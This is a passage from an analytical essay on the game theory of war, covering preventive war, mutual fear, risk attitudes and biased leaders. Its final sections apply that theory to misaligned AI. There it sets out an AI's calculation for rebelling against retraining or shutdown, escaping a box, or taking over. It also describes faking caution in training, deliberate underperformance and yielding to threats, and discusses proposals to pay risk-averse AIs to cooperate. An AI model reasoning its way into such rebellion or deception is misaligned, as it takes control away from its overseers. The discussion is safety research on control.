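The size of the shift is also hard to predict. For a risk-neutral lagging state, a 50% chance that its prospects will fall by 0.4 is equivalent to a certain fall of 0.2. If an attack would destroy a fifth of the stake, the state would attack to prevent a certain fall of 0.4 but not a 50% chance of one. Better information about its rival's progress would not necessarily make the state more cautious, since it might learn that the rival was further ahead than it had thought.

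The leading state could also reduce the motive for an attack by giving up part of its advantage, as B did in the two-year example. It would have to transfer something it couldn't easily take back, such as advanced chips or a copy of its AI system, rather than access to the system that it could later withdraw. But it might fear that its rival would use what it transferred to overtake it.

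## Repeated dealings, the cost of staying armed and mutual fear

Two sides with no one to enforce their agreements may still keep them because each can punish the other later. The usual model is a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat indefinitely. Suppose in each period each side gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both fight, while a side that attacks a cooperator gets T = 5 and its victim gets S = 0. Both follow a rule of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other side attacks and then fighting in every later period.

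A side that keeps cooperating gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is its discount factor. A side that attacks gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that attacks gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later period, so it refrains from attacking only if it cares enough about those later periods.

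Suppose that A does better in open conflict, with a P of 2, and nothing else changes. A's threshold rises to 2/3 while B's stays at 0.5. If both have a discount factor of 0.6, B would keep the peace but A would not, because retaliation would lower A's payoff by only 1 per period. In the notation for a disputed stake, R is A's share q and P is its payoff from fighting, p − c_A. As p − c_A rises towards q, the threshold rises towards 1. If p − c_A exceeds q, A prefers fighting to the status quo, and the threat of endless fighting cannot deter it, however patient it is.

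Permanent retaliation also hurts the side that carries it out. After an attack both sides get 1 per period, and both would gain by returning to cooperation. If each expects the other to forgive after one period of fighting, an attacker gains 2 now and loses 2 a period later, so attacking is worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. If they forgive after two periods, attacking is worthwhile only below about 0.62. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, find a similar weakness in a model of war as a series of battles. Both sides want to settle as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight long enough to deter a surprise attack. The threat of punishment therefore deters attacks less than the formula implies when the two sides can renegotiate.

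### When winning removes the rival

A victim must also survive to retaliate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that concern for the future can be a reason to fight if winning today brings a lasting advantage.

Suppose a stake is worth 1 in each of two periods and the sides are equally strong, so each would win a war with probability p = 0.5. In peace, each side gets half the stake and spends 0.2 per period on arms to protect it. War lowers each side's payoff by a further 0.15 in the first period. The winner takes the whole stake in both periods and needs no arms in the second, because it no longer has a rival.

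| | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed peace | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3δ |
| War | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 + 0.5δ |

War is better when 0.2δ is greater than 0.15, which means when δ exceeds 0.75. A longer future makes war more attractive still. The threshold falls to 0.5 with three periods and to 0.43 if the stake recurs indefinitely. In that last case, if a is each side's spending on arms per period and k is its extra cost of war, each side prefers war when

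δ > k/(a + k).

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) derives this condition for two equal sides. Unlike in the account of preventive war, neither side has to be in decline, and no payment from one to the other could keep the peace, because above the threshold the two sides together get less from armed peace than from war. Both would do better still by disarming and sharing the stake, which would give each 0.5 + 0.5δ in the two-period example, but they fight because neither could trust a treaty on arms.

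The assumption that a war removes the loser for good is strong. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without a total military victory. If war in the indefinite version of the example had only a 36% chance of removing the loser, and the two sides otherwise went back to their armed peace, the threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.68. The winner may also have other rivals, in which case it must keep most of its army.

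McBride and Skaperdas say the main result still holds when a side drops out only after losing several small conflicts. They also suggest that the hope of eventual dominance kept the First World War going after trench warfare had made the stalemate obvious to almost everyone. This conjecture would help explain long wars, which private information explains poorly.

### Paying for deterrence

Powell reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which each state divides its resources between consumption and arms. Let the two states' combined resources be 1 per period, let m_A and m_B be what they spend on arms in peacetime, and let d be the fraction of resources that a war would destroy. If both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when

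d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)g,

where g is the difference between a state's chance of winning when it arms for an attack and its chance when its rival does. If each state spends 0.1 on arms and g is 0.1, one of them will attack unless war would destroy at least 27% of their resources. If g were zero, the figure would be 20%, the combined cost of deterrence.

Powell's example is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared doing so indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. The letter shows that a leader compared the burden of deterrence with the burden of war. It is less helpful in distinguishing Powell's mechanism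 from the preventive motive, because the Soviet Union had not yet built a large nuclear force and would be harder to defeat once it had one. The United States did not attack and kept paying for deterrence.

Most states spend far less on their militaries than Eisenhower feared. McBride and Skaperdas put average military spending in 2007 at around 2.5% of GDP. If two patient states each spend that share and gain nothing by attacking first, Powell's condition would justify war only if the war permanently destroyed less than 2.5% of their combined resources. The argument is therefore more plausible for heavily armed rivals than for states in general.

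But each side also chooses how much to spend on arms. Leventoğlu and Slantchev credit Powell with the point that deterrence may cost more than fighting, and they cite later work by Slantchev in which private information leads states to arm in ways that cause war for this reason. Patience can have the same effect. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its arms, more patient sides arm more because victory brings a longer stream of benefits, and this makes peace more expensive. With the costs in the indefinite example and the ratio form of the contest success function (m = 1), the threshold for war falls from 0.43 to 0.33 under their formula.

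*The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up study, criticises these models for assuming that war is equally destructive however heavily the sides are armed. If larger arsenals do more damage, cooperation becomes more likely. Suppose each side's extra cost of war, k, is always twice its spending on arms, a. The threshold for war in the indefinite case is then 2/3 at every level of arms spending, whereas with a fixed k it falls towards zero as spending grows.

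### A longer future in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at UCLA, in three sessions of 24. In each match, two players competed for 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30 that stood for arming. Each player chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each got 20 points in every round after the fee. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points in the first round, so after the fee the winner got 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner got 100 and the loser got nothing.

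The experimenters varied the chance that a match would continue after each round. Flipping has the higher expected payoff when that chance is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Players who chose to flip | Matches in which both split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
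| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A single player could start a fight, so peace became rare in the longer games even though about a third of players still chose to split. The experiment used the same three continuation probabilities as an earlier one by Pedro Dal Bó, in which people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when another round was more likely. Victims could retaliate in Dal Bó's game. In this one the loser was out of the game, and people cooperated less when another round was more likely.

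As in Tingley's experiment, the theory predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. Flipping was worth 15 points more than splitting when the chance of another round was 0.5, and 75 points more when it was 0.75, yet the share of players who flipped hardly changed. Only 39 of the 72 players flipped more often in both of the longer games than in the single-round game. Some of the others may have disliked the risk of losing everything or the inequality a fight produced.

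The experiment's rules also meant that a pair that split could not fight later, neither player could offer the other a larger share, and they could not agree to stop paying the arming fee. So the experiment shows that many people recognise the incentive to fight for a lasting advantage, but not how often they would find an alternative if the rules allowed one. McBride and Skaperdas point out that patient parties also have more reason to pay for courts and other institutions that could enforce a limit on arms.

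### Fear of the other side's fear

A side may also attack when it would much rather have peace, because it expects the other side to attack. The standard model is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. Suppose each side gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if it attacks a cooperator, 1 if both attack, and 0 if it cooperates while the other attacks. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by attacking a cooperator. Mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria.

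If A thinks that B will attack with probability h, A expects 4(1 − h) from cooperating and 3(1 − h) + h from attacking. It cooperates when

1 − h ≥ h,

that is, when it gives B at least a 50% chance of cooperating.

A dispute between two equal sides has this structure when striking first raises a side's chance of winning by less than fighting costs. If attacking first raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.2, each side again waits only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to wait. In general, the required likelihood is the gain from striking first divided by the cost of fighting, so if the gain were 0.05 instead of 0.1, 25% would be enough. One argument for putting nuclear missiles in underground silos and submarines during the Cold War was that weapons that can survive a first strike reduce what either side would gain by striking first, so each side can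 hold back with less confidence that the other will too.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of the same kind. Suppose each side chooses between permanent retaliation and attacking in every period, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the start of this section. At a discount factor of 0.6, a side should choose permanent retaliation only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will do the same. At 0.75, the required chance falls to 20%. So even when δ meets the condition for cooperation to be possible, each side must still think the other is likely enough to cooperate.

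### How small doubts spread

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. A might attack because it fears B, or because it fears that B fears A, and so on, and each further step might add to the danger. He asked whether an explicit model could produce this "multiplier" effect.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models how mutual fear can cause an arms race. Two players each decide whether to acquire new weapons. There is a small chance that a player wants to arm whatever the other does. Otherwise, the player would prefer that neither armed, but would rather arm if the other is going to. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain.

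The survey by Baliga and Sjöström applies the same reasoning to attacks. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. Each side would also suffer a private loss from attacking, perhaps from condemnation at home, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.08 to 0.29. A side whose private loss is below 0.1 gains by attacking even a peaceful opponent. About 10% of sides are in this position, and the rest would rather wait if they could be sure the other side would too.

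If a side thinks its opponent will attack with probability h, it does better to attack when its private cost is less than 0.1 + 0.2h. If only the hawks attack, h is about 0.1, so the threshold is about 0.12 and a side with a cost of 0.11 should attack too. That raises h, which leads sides with slightly higher costs to attack as well.

| Step in the reasoning | Share of sides that attack |
| --- | --- |
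| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 100% |

Between steps, each side only thinks further about what the other will do. At the end every side attacks, although all of them, including the hawks, would be better off if both waited.

War is no longer certain if the private cost can be as high as 0.33, because 12% of sides would then be too reluctant to attack even when they expected an attack. The spread of fear would stop with 40% of sides attacking, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one of two sides attacks. The prediction of certain war therefore depends on whether some sides would never attack, which is hard to observe in advance. It also requires each side to follow a long chain of reasoning about the other, and real leaders may well stop after two or three steps.

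Hobbes thought that the wicked might be fewer than the righteous, but that "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting". Errors can add to this suspicion, as when a faulty warning system makes a country believe that a war has started. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. If both sides know about a false alarm, the side that caused it can presumably excuse the other's reaction, but a side that doesn't know about the alarm sees an unprovoked attack.

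### Restraint and toughness

Since most players in these models want peace, talking can help more than it does in a dispute over who gets what. *Arms Races and Negotiations* shows that if committed hawks are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players talk before deciding whether to arm, and the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

Visible restraint can also help. Andrew Kydd formalised this idea in 1997. In the version in Baliga and Sjöström's survey, a side must mobilise before it can attack, and each side can see whether the other has mobilised. With the numbers in the table, only about 15% of sides now mobilise, and the chance of war falls from certainty to about 18%. Nearly all of the remaining wars involve a hawk. Sides that show restraint take a risk, because one opponent in ten will attack them while they are unprepared. They accept it because mobilising would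 provoke a fight with a frightened opponent who had also mobilised.

In a game of chicken, each side wants to press its claim if the other will give way, so restraint is the wrong signal. A show of toughness can make an opponent back down, though in a stag hunt it can start the war. Baliga and Sjöström find that raising the cost of war can make war more likely in a game of chicken. In their model, each side can try to seize more than its half of the stake. War follows if both succeed. If only one succeeds, the other concedes as much as it would lose by fighting. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and costs anything from 0 to 0.2, an amount known only to the side making it. When the cost of war to each side rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a successful seizure brings a larger concession, so each side is more likely to try, and the chance of war rises from about 1% to 7%.

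Historians still disagree about whether mutual fear or a desire for expansion led to war in 1914. Fred Iklé attributed the rush to mobilise and attack to each power's fear that the enemy would strike a decisive blow first. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territorial and commercial expansion. If he was right, reassurance from Germany's neighbours would have done little to prevent the war.

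## Risk attitudes, limited wants and decision-makers who do not bear the cost

Whether reassurance can prevent a war depends on what the other side wants, including its attitude to risk. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that both sides are risk-neutral. A risk-averse or risk-seeking side may make the opposite choice from a risk-neutral side with the same chance of winning and the same cost of fighting.

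Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs nothing. Winning the whole stake has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, so fighting gives A an expected utility of 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the stake gives A the same utility, since √0.25 = 0.5, so A prefers any share above 0.25 to fighting. The same is true of B, which will therefore leave A up to 0.75. The bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75 even though fighting costs nothing.

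If A wins with probability p, this range runs from p² to 1 − (1 − p)², so its width is 2p(1 − p). The width is 0.5 when the sides are evenly matched and 0.18 when A has a 90% chance of winning. Risk aversion therefore widens the range most when the winner is hardest to predict. For risk-neutral sides, the width depends only on the costs.

The weak side from the first section had a 20% chance of winning and a 0.05 share, and it preferred to fight at a cost of 0.1. With square-root utility, its share is worth √0.05 ≈ 0.22, so it would keep the peace even if fighting had no cost.

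Risk aversion also weakens a side's bargaining position. If fighting is free and the sides are evenly matched, a risk-neutral A can hold out for half the stake. An opponent who knows that A has square-root utility can offer slightly more than a quarter and expect A to accept.

### Sides that like to gamble

A risk-seeking side values each additional unit of the stake more than the last. If its utility is the square of its share, an even chance of winning the whole stake is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.71 of it. Two such sides would together demand 1.41 times the stake to avoid fighting.

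The table adds a cost of fighting that reduces each side's utility by 0.1. The sides are evenly matched in every row.

| A | B | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | Risk-averse | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | 0.63 | 0.60 | None |
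| Risk-seeking | Risk-seeking | 0.63 | 0.37 | None |

If even one side is risk-seeking, there may be no fixed division that both prefer to war, but a cautious opponent may concede enough to keep the peace. Two risk-seeking sides could also avoid the damage of war by holding a lottery, if they could trust each other to accept the result.

Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets that will, on average, destroy his own state. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he allows that Hitler may have been. But a side that does not seek risk may still gamble on war if peace would ruin it.

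### Facing ruin

Suppose A needs half the stake to survive and cares about nothing else. It holds 0.3 of the stake and has a 20% chance of winning a fight. A fights, because peace means certain ruin and fighting gives it some chance of survival. It would accept a share of 0.5 instead, but if B is risk-neutral and its cost of fighting is 0.1, B expects 0.7 from war and will not leave A more than 0.3.

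If A instead holds 0.6 and would win nine fights in ten, it is sure to survive without fighting. Fighting would only add a 10% risk of ruin, so A does not attack. The same need to survive makes A reckless when it is weak and cautious when it is strong. An opponent that reduces what A holds from 0.6 to 0.4 to make itself safer may therefore provoke an attack.

A's choice also depends on its deadline. If A holds 0.4, needs 0.5, and its share grows by 0.05 a year in peacetime, it can wait if the deadline is two years away, but if it has only one year, its best chance is to fight now.

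An AI system may be in a similar position if it has goals its developers did not intend and expects them to retrain it or shut it down. It may think that a rebellion would probably fail but that cooperating would do nothing for its goals. One way to change its choice is to give it something it would lose by rebelling.

### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

How much an agent needs to be given depends on how quickly its wants are satisfied. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, considers an agent that wants up to n copies of a particular genome. The agent can choose between a trillionth of the universe for certain and a 10% chance of all of it.

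If a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, the sure option gives the agent everything it wants, and the gamble gives it a tenth as much on average. If n copies would fill the universe, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times more than the sure option. The agent prefers the gamble when n copies would take up more than a hundred-billionth of the universe, so even fairly large wants can be satisfied with a tiny share of it.

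Salamon suggests that an agent that wanted far more copies than the universe could hold might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. A 10^−20 chance of making 10^200 copies is worth 10^180 copies on average. Such an agent might still be fairly risk-averse about ordinary resources, because doubling its territory would not double its ability to do physics experiments. This argument is much weaker than the one about small wants, because controlling everything might give the agent a slightly better chance of finding the new physics, and even a slight improvement would be worth an enormous amount to it.

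Salamon also considers an AI that cares only about the next second's reward and so never plans an escape that would take longer than that. But she points out that it might tamper with the clock that measures the second, or try to build a time machine if it had a more robust notion of time.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes finding out which of an AI's wants take few resources to satisfy, and satisfying them. The essay's example is an AI that would refuse to trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% risk of getting 0. If this AI maximises expected utility, even a successful takeover is worth no more than about 1.01 to it. Redwood Research warns that an AI whose easily met wants are satisfied might try less hard or be driven mainly by more ambitious goals. It also doesn't expect the method to work once AIs are vastly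 more powerful than people.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AIs easy to satisfy, whatever they turn out to want. Developers would train AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last, then pay them to cooperate. The AIs could spend the money on their own goals, subject to safety checks. Developers would still try to give them good goals, and risk aversion would be a safeguard in case that failed.

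Their suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. In their main example α is 0.01. Having nothing is then worth 0, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and no amount of money is worth more than 1.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and leave it with nothing if it failed. Let g be the probability it gives to receiving a promised payment x if it cooperates. Rebelling is worth at most p, even if success would bring unlimited resources. The AI therefore cooperates if

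g(1 − e^(−αx)) > p.

Solving for x gives

x > (1/α) ln(g/(g − p)).

This has a solution only if g is greater than p, meaning that the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling. Some finite payment is then always enough. Otherwise, the formula gives no payment that can match unlimited gain.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds, p | Chance of payment, g | Payment needed when α is 0.01 |
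| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 60% | $179 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill round the third figure up to $394, which is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs and the same ability to win would demand 98% of the universe to keep the peace, since 0.5/0.51 is 0.98.

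The proposal doesn't depend on getting α exactly right. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.9 million, which a developer might still find worthwhile for a very capable AI. Making α too large is more dangerous. With an α of 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. If α were above about 0.07, it would try to steal the $10.

With this utility function, adding the same amount to every outcome also does not change which gamble the AI prefers, so getting richer does not make it more willing to take risks. Trainers can therefore judge its choices without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has. If many copies of the AI would each reject their own independent gamble alone, they would not prefer to accept all the gambles together.

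Thornley and MacAskill would pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, and think it might also accept money to reveal its goals or to stop deliberately underperforming. If a safety task would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe for doing it, but the AI in their example would want about $2.

### Whether caution at low stakes would last

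Trainers can offer an AI gambles over small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training with prizes below $1,000 and then testing with prizes of up to $100,000. Very small gambles would teach the AI little, because an AI with an α of 0.01 should prefer a 50% chance of $10 to a sure $4, just as a risk-neutral AI would.

Thornley and five coauthors tested this kind of generalisation on small language models. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes, then gave it choices at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. Before training, the model chose the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time. That rate rose to about 70% with the two most effective methods, to 52% with training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 39% when the researchers directly altered the model's internal activations.

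The effect is large, but a model that still gambles about three times in ten is not a reliable safeguard. Its answers to questions about astronomical stakes may also not show what a more capable model would do if it had a real opportunity.

A misaligned AI might also fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill reply that caution is simple enough to teach before an AI understands its situation well enough to deceive its trainers. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. They also argue that risk aversion is a broader target than obedience, since an AI can want anything as long as its appetite for resources levels off. These arguments seem to justify trying the training. They don't seem to justify relying on it, because an AI might learn caution about dollars without learning caution about power.

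### Would it only delay a rebellion?

A cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain to win. In a comment on *Risk averse AIs*, the post that announced the proposal, Ryan argues that humanity might be better off with AIs that take risks, because they would attempt takeovers that were likely to fail, and each failure would warn people of the danger.

Thornley replies that people would have to accept a real chance of losing, perhaps more than 1%, to tempt a risk-neutral AI into trying. A cautious AI could provide evidence more safely. For example, anyone could give it money to donate to a particular charity and watch it spend the money on something else. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the same objection and was similarly told that evidence an AI gave in exchange for payment would work like a warning shot without the damage.

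Ryan answers that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a paid confession. He is probably right, since critics could dismiss a confession as a quirk of one model. But he still guesses that risk-averse AIs would be better overall, because they could do useful work and also provide evidence.

Neither side claims that payment would restrain an AI that was nearly certain of success. Thornley and MacAskill hope that earlier, weaker AIs would help people align such a system before it became that powerful. Without that help, the proposal would achieve little beyond delay.

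### Bribes, threats and fear of catastrophe

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, someone else might buy its help against its developers. Thornley and MacAskill answer that an outsider could not make up for a lack of trust by offering more. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance of receiving anything from an outsider, it will stay loyal even if the outsider offers the universe.

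Threats are harder to deal with because the AI's utility has an upper limit but no lower one. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, counting each red one as a lost dollar. It would give up a near-certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. In the discussion, Wei Dai asks what such an AI would do if an adversary threatened to make red paperclips unless the AI helped.

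Thornley replies that the AI should compare how much refusing multiplies the chance that the adversary carries out the threat with how much giving in multiplies the chance that the AI loses the means of softening the damage. Suppose refusing raises the chance of the threatened harm from 1% to 3%, and giving in raises the chance of losing the developers' help from 20% to 80%. The chance of harm with no help is then 0.6% if the AI refuses (3% × 20%) and 0.8% if it gives in (1% × 80%), so it refuses.

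Dai objects that some threats, if carried out, would do damage that no payment could reduce. The second ratio would then be 1, and even an unlikely threat would work if refusing made it slightly more likely to be carried out. Thornley suggests that developers could pay the AI for reporting threats or even make small threats of their own, though he isn't sure they would find this ethically acceptable. I expect threats to be a more serious weakness than bribes, because the AI's utility function gives little weight to large rewards but overwhelming weight to large losses.

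Fear of catastrophe could also lead the AI to rebel even if it has no adversary. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent but a payment would only soften. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of an unsoftened catastrophe. Cooperating with a 51% chance of payment leaves a 0.2 × 0.49 = 9.8% chance, so the AI still cooperates. This assumes it could spend the money usefully during the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, since the AI might try to wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse future.

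### Whether a cautious AI would do good work

Alex Mallen, another participant in the discussion, argues that an AI running a large company or trying to slow an AI race would have to take risks. Thornley replies that the AI only needs to be cautious about its own money. Hedge funds design bonuses that lead risk-averse traders to take suitable risks with the fund's money, and developers could do something similar with AIs.

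Mallen also worries that payments can only buy work as good as the developers can measure. Steven Byrnes gives the example of an AI that must advise people on how to control a more powerful system. Flattering advice would earn $500 today and lead to disaster later, while honest advice might be unwelcome and go unpaid, so caring about the $500 would make the AI's advice worse.

Thornley answers that developers should pay the AI a basic wage whether or not they adopt its advice, and add a bonus if they later find that the advice was good. Flattery would earn only the wage, while honest advice would also give the AI a chance of the bonus. Delaying payment need not cost much. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment worth $393 today would have to be about $633 if it came five years later.

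This removes the reward for flattery in Byrnes's example, but it works only if the AI believes that people will survive, judge its work correctly and keep their promise. Even then, the quality of its work might be limited by how well its developers can eventually evaluate it.

### Leaders who share the gains but not the losses

In all these examples, the agent that chooses to fight also suffers the consequences, but a political leader may not. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli compare a leader's share of a country's potential gains from war with the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. They call the ratio of the first share to the second political bias, b. A leader with b = 1 weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would.

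Suppose that two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes goods worth 20 from the loser. Each country has an expected gain of 0.5 × 20 = 10 and an expected loss of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. An unbiased leader therefore prefers peace. A biased leader prefers war when

10b > 20,

so a leader whose share of the gains is more than twice as large as their share of the losses will want to fight.

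If A's leader has a b of 3, they value the war at 30 − 20 = 10. An unbiased leader of B expects to lose 10 and would pay up to that amount to avoid the war. If A's leader takes the same share of a payment as of the gains from war, just over 3.3 is enough to make them prefer peace. Both countries are then better off than if they had fought, provided that A keeps the agreement. A's citizens might want a biased leader, since an unbiased one could not have obtained the payment.

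If both leaders have a b of 3, both expect to benefit from war, so neither will pay the other to avoid it, even though each country expects to lose 10. The leaders agree about the odds and could sign an enforceable treaty, so the war requires neither private information nor a commitment problem.

Sparing leaders the costs of war would not be enough to make them prefer war to every division. If A's leader bore none of c_A and B's leader bore none of c_B, the bargaining range would shrink to the single division x = p, which both leaders would still be willing to accept. They would prefer war only if they also valued what they might win more than what they might lose.

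This bias can also prolong a war. A leader who will lose office without a victory has no personal reason to accept a compromise, even if the chance of victory is only one in ten and other people suffer the harm from the fighting. George Downs and David Rocke called this gambling for resurrection. It resembles the earlier example of a side facing ruin, except that peace would ruin the leader rather than the country.

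### Spite and enjoyment of fighting

Some agents may see their opponent's losses as a benefit. Suppose A subtracts s_A times B's payoff from its own, and B does the same to A with s_B. If s_A is 0.5, A would give up 0.5 to make B lose 1. Comparing a settlement with a fight for each side gives a bargaining range with a width of

(c_A + c_B)(1 − s_A s_B) / ((1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)).

If neither side is spiteful, the width is the usual c_A + c_B. If both costs are 0.1 and both sides have a spite of 0.5, the width falls from 0.2 to about 0.07. If both sides have a spite of 1, it falls to zero, because each side values damage to its opponent as much as it dislikes damage to itself.

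If only A is spiteful, the range of settlements both sides would accept never disappears, however large s_A is, unless the required terms exceed the whole stake. Spite makes A demand more, but B does not enjoy A's losses and will still make concessions to avoid its own. With even odds, costs of 0.1 for each side and an s_A of 1, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while B will still concede up to 0.6.

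A side may also enjoy the fighting itself, but this rules out a settlement only if its enjoyment exceeds the other side's cost. If fighting is worth an extra 0.05 to A and costs B 0.1, both sides still prefer a settlement that gives A between p + 0.05 and p + 0.1. Sheremeta's contest for a prize of zero, described earlier, suggests that many people like winning for its own sake, but their willingness to spend a little in a laboratory is poor evidence that they would enjoy a war.

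A reputation for spite can be useful because an opponent may offer better terms to someone who would enjoy hurting them. People who are not spiteful therefore have a reason to pretend they are, just as people who lack resolve have a reason to feign it. If both sides pretend convincingly, they may fight even though neither would enjoy it.

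## When a capable AI would gain by fighting humans

An AI with goals that its developers did not intend could have reason to fight people even if it bore them no ill will. People hold resources that it could use, and they can switch it off. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with a wide variety of goals would try to acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, responded that a weaker AI is safer both because it is less likely to win a fight and because it is therefore less likely to start one.

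Suppose a failed takeover would leave an AI with nothing, and its best peaceful option is worth some fraction of what a successful takeover is worth to it. The AI attempts a takeover when its chance of success exceeds that fraction. If all fractions from 0 to 1 are equally likely, an AI that would succeed 80% of the time has an 80% chance of trying, so the overall risk of a successful takeover is 64%. Halving its chance of success to 40% cuts the overall risk to 16%.

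In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman limits the argument to AIs that are unsure of winning, since a sufficiently powerful AI could seize whatever people offered it. In her talk on their joint work, Salamon describes an AI confined to a box. The AI estimates that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of getting out and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward.

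If a takeover is worth 1 to the AI and shutdown is worth 0, it cooperates when

g × r > 0.8,

where r is the value of the reward and g is the chance it gives to receiving it. If the AI is 95% sure that people will pay, r must be more than 0.84. An AI with modest wants might get that much from a tiny share of the universe, but a risk-neutral AI would demand 84% of it. If the AI is less than 80% sure, no reward is enough, because r can't be more than 1.

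Salamon therefore distinguishes three ranges of power. An AI much weaker than people is no threat. In the middle range, the AI is less likely to escape than to receive the promised reward, so a deal is possible. Above that, it is more likely to win than people are to keep their promise, so no deal will restrain it. The boundary between the middle and upper ranges depends on how reliably people keep their promises as well as on the AI's strength.

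### When takeover is worth its cost

Salamon's AI makes a single choice, but an AI might expect to work under human control for a long time, with some risk of shutdown throughout. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models this situation. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it operates. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability s after each step. If it takes over, it loses one step's reward and a further amount C, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

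With a discount factor of δ, cooperating for good is worth

1 + δ(1 − s) + δ²(1 − s)² + … = 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)),

and taking over at once is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − C.

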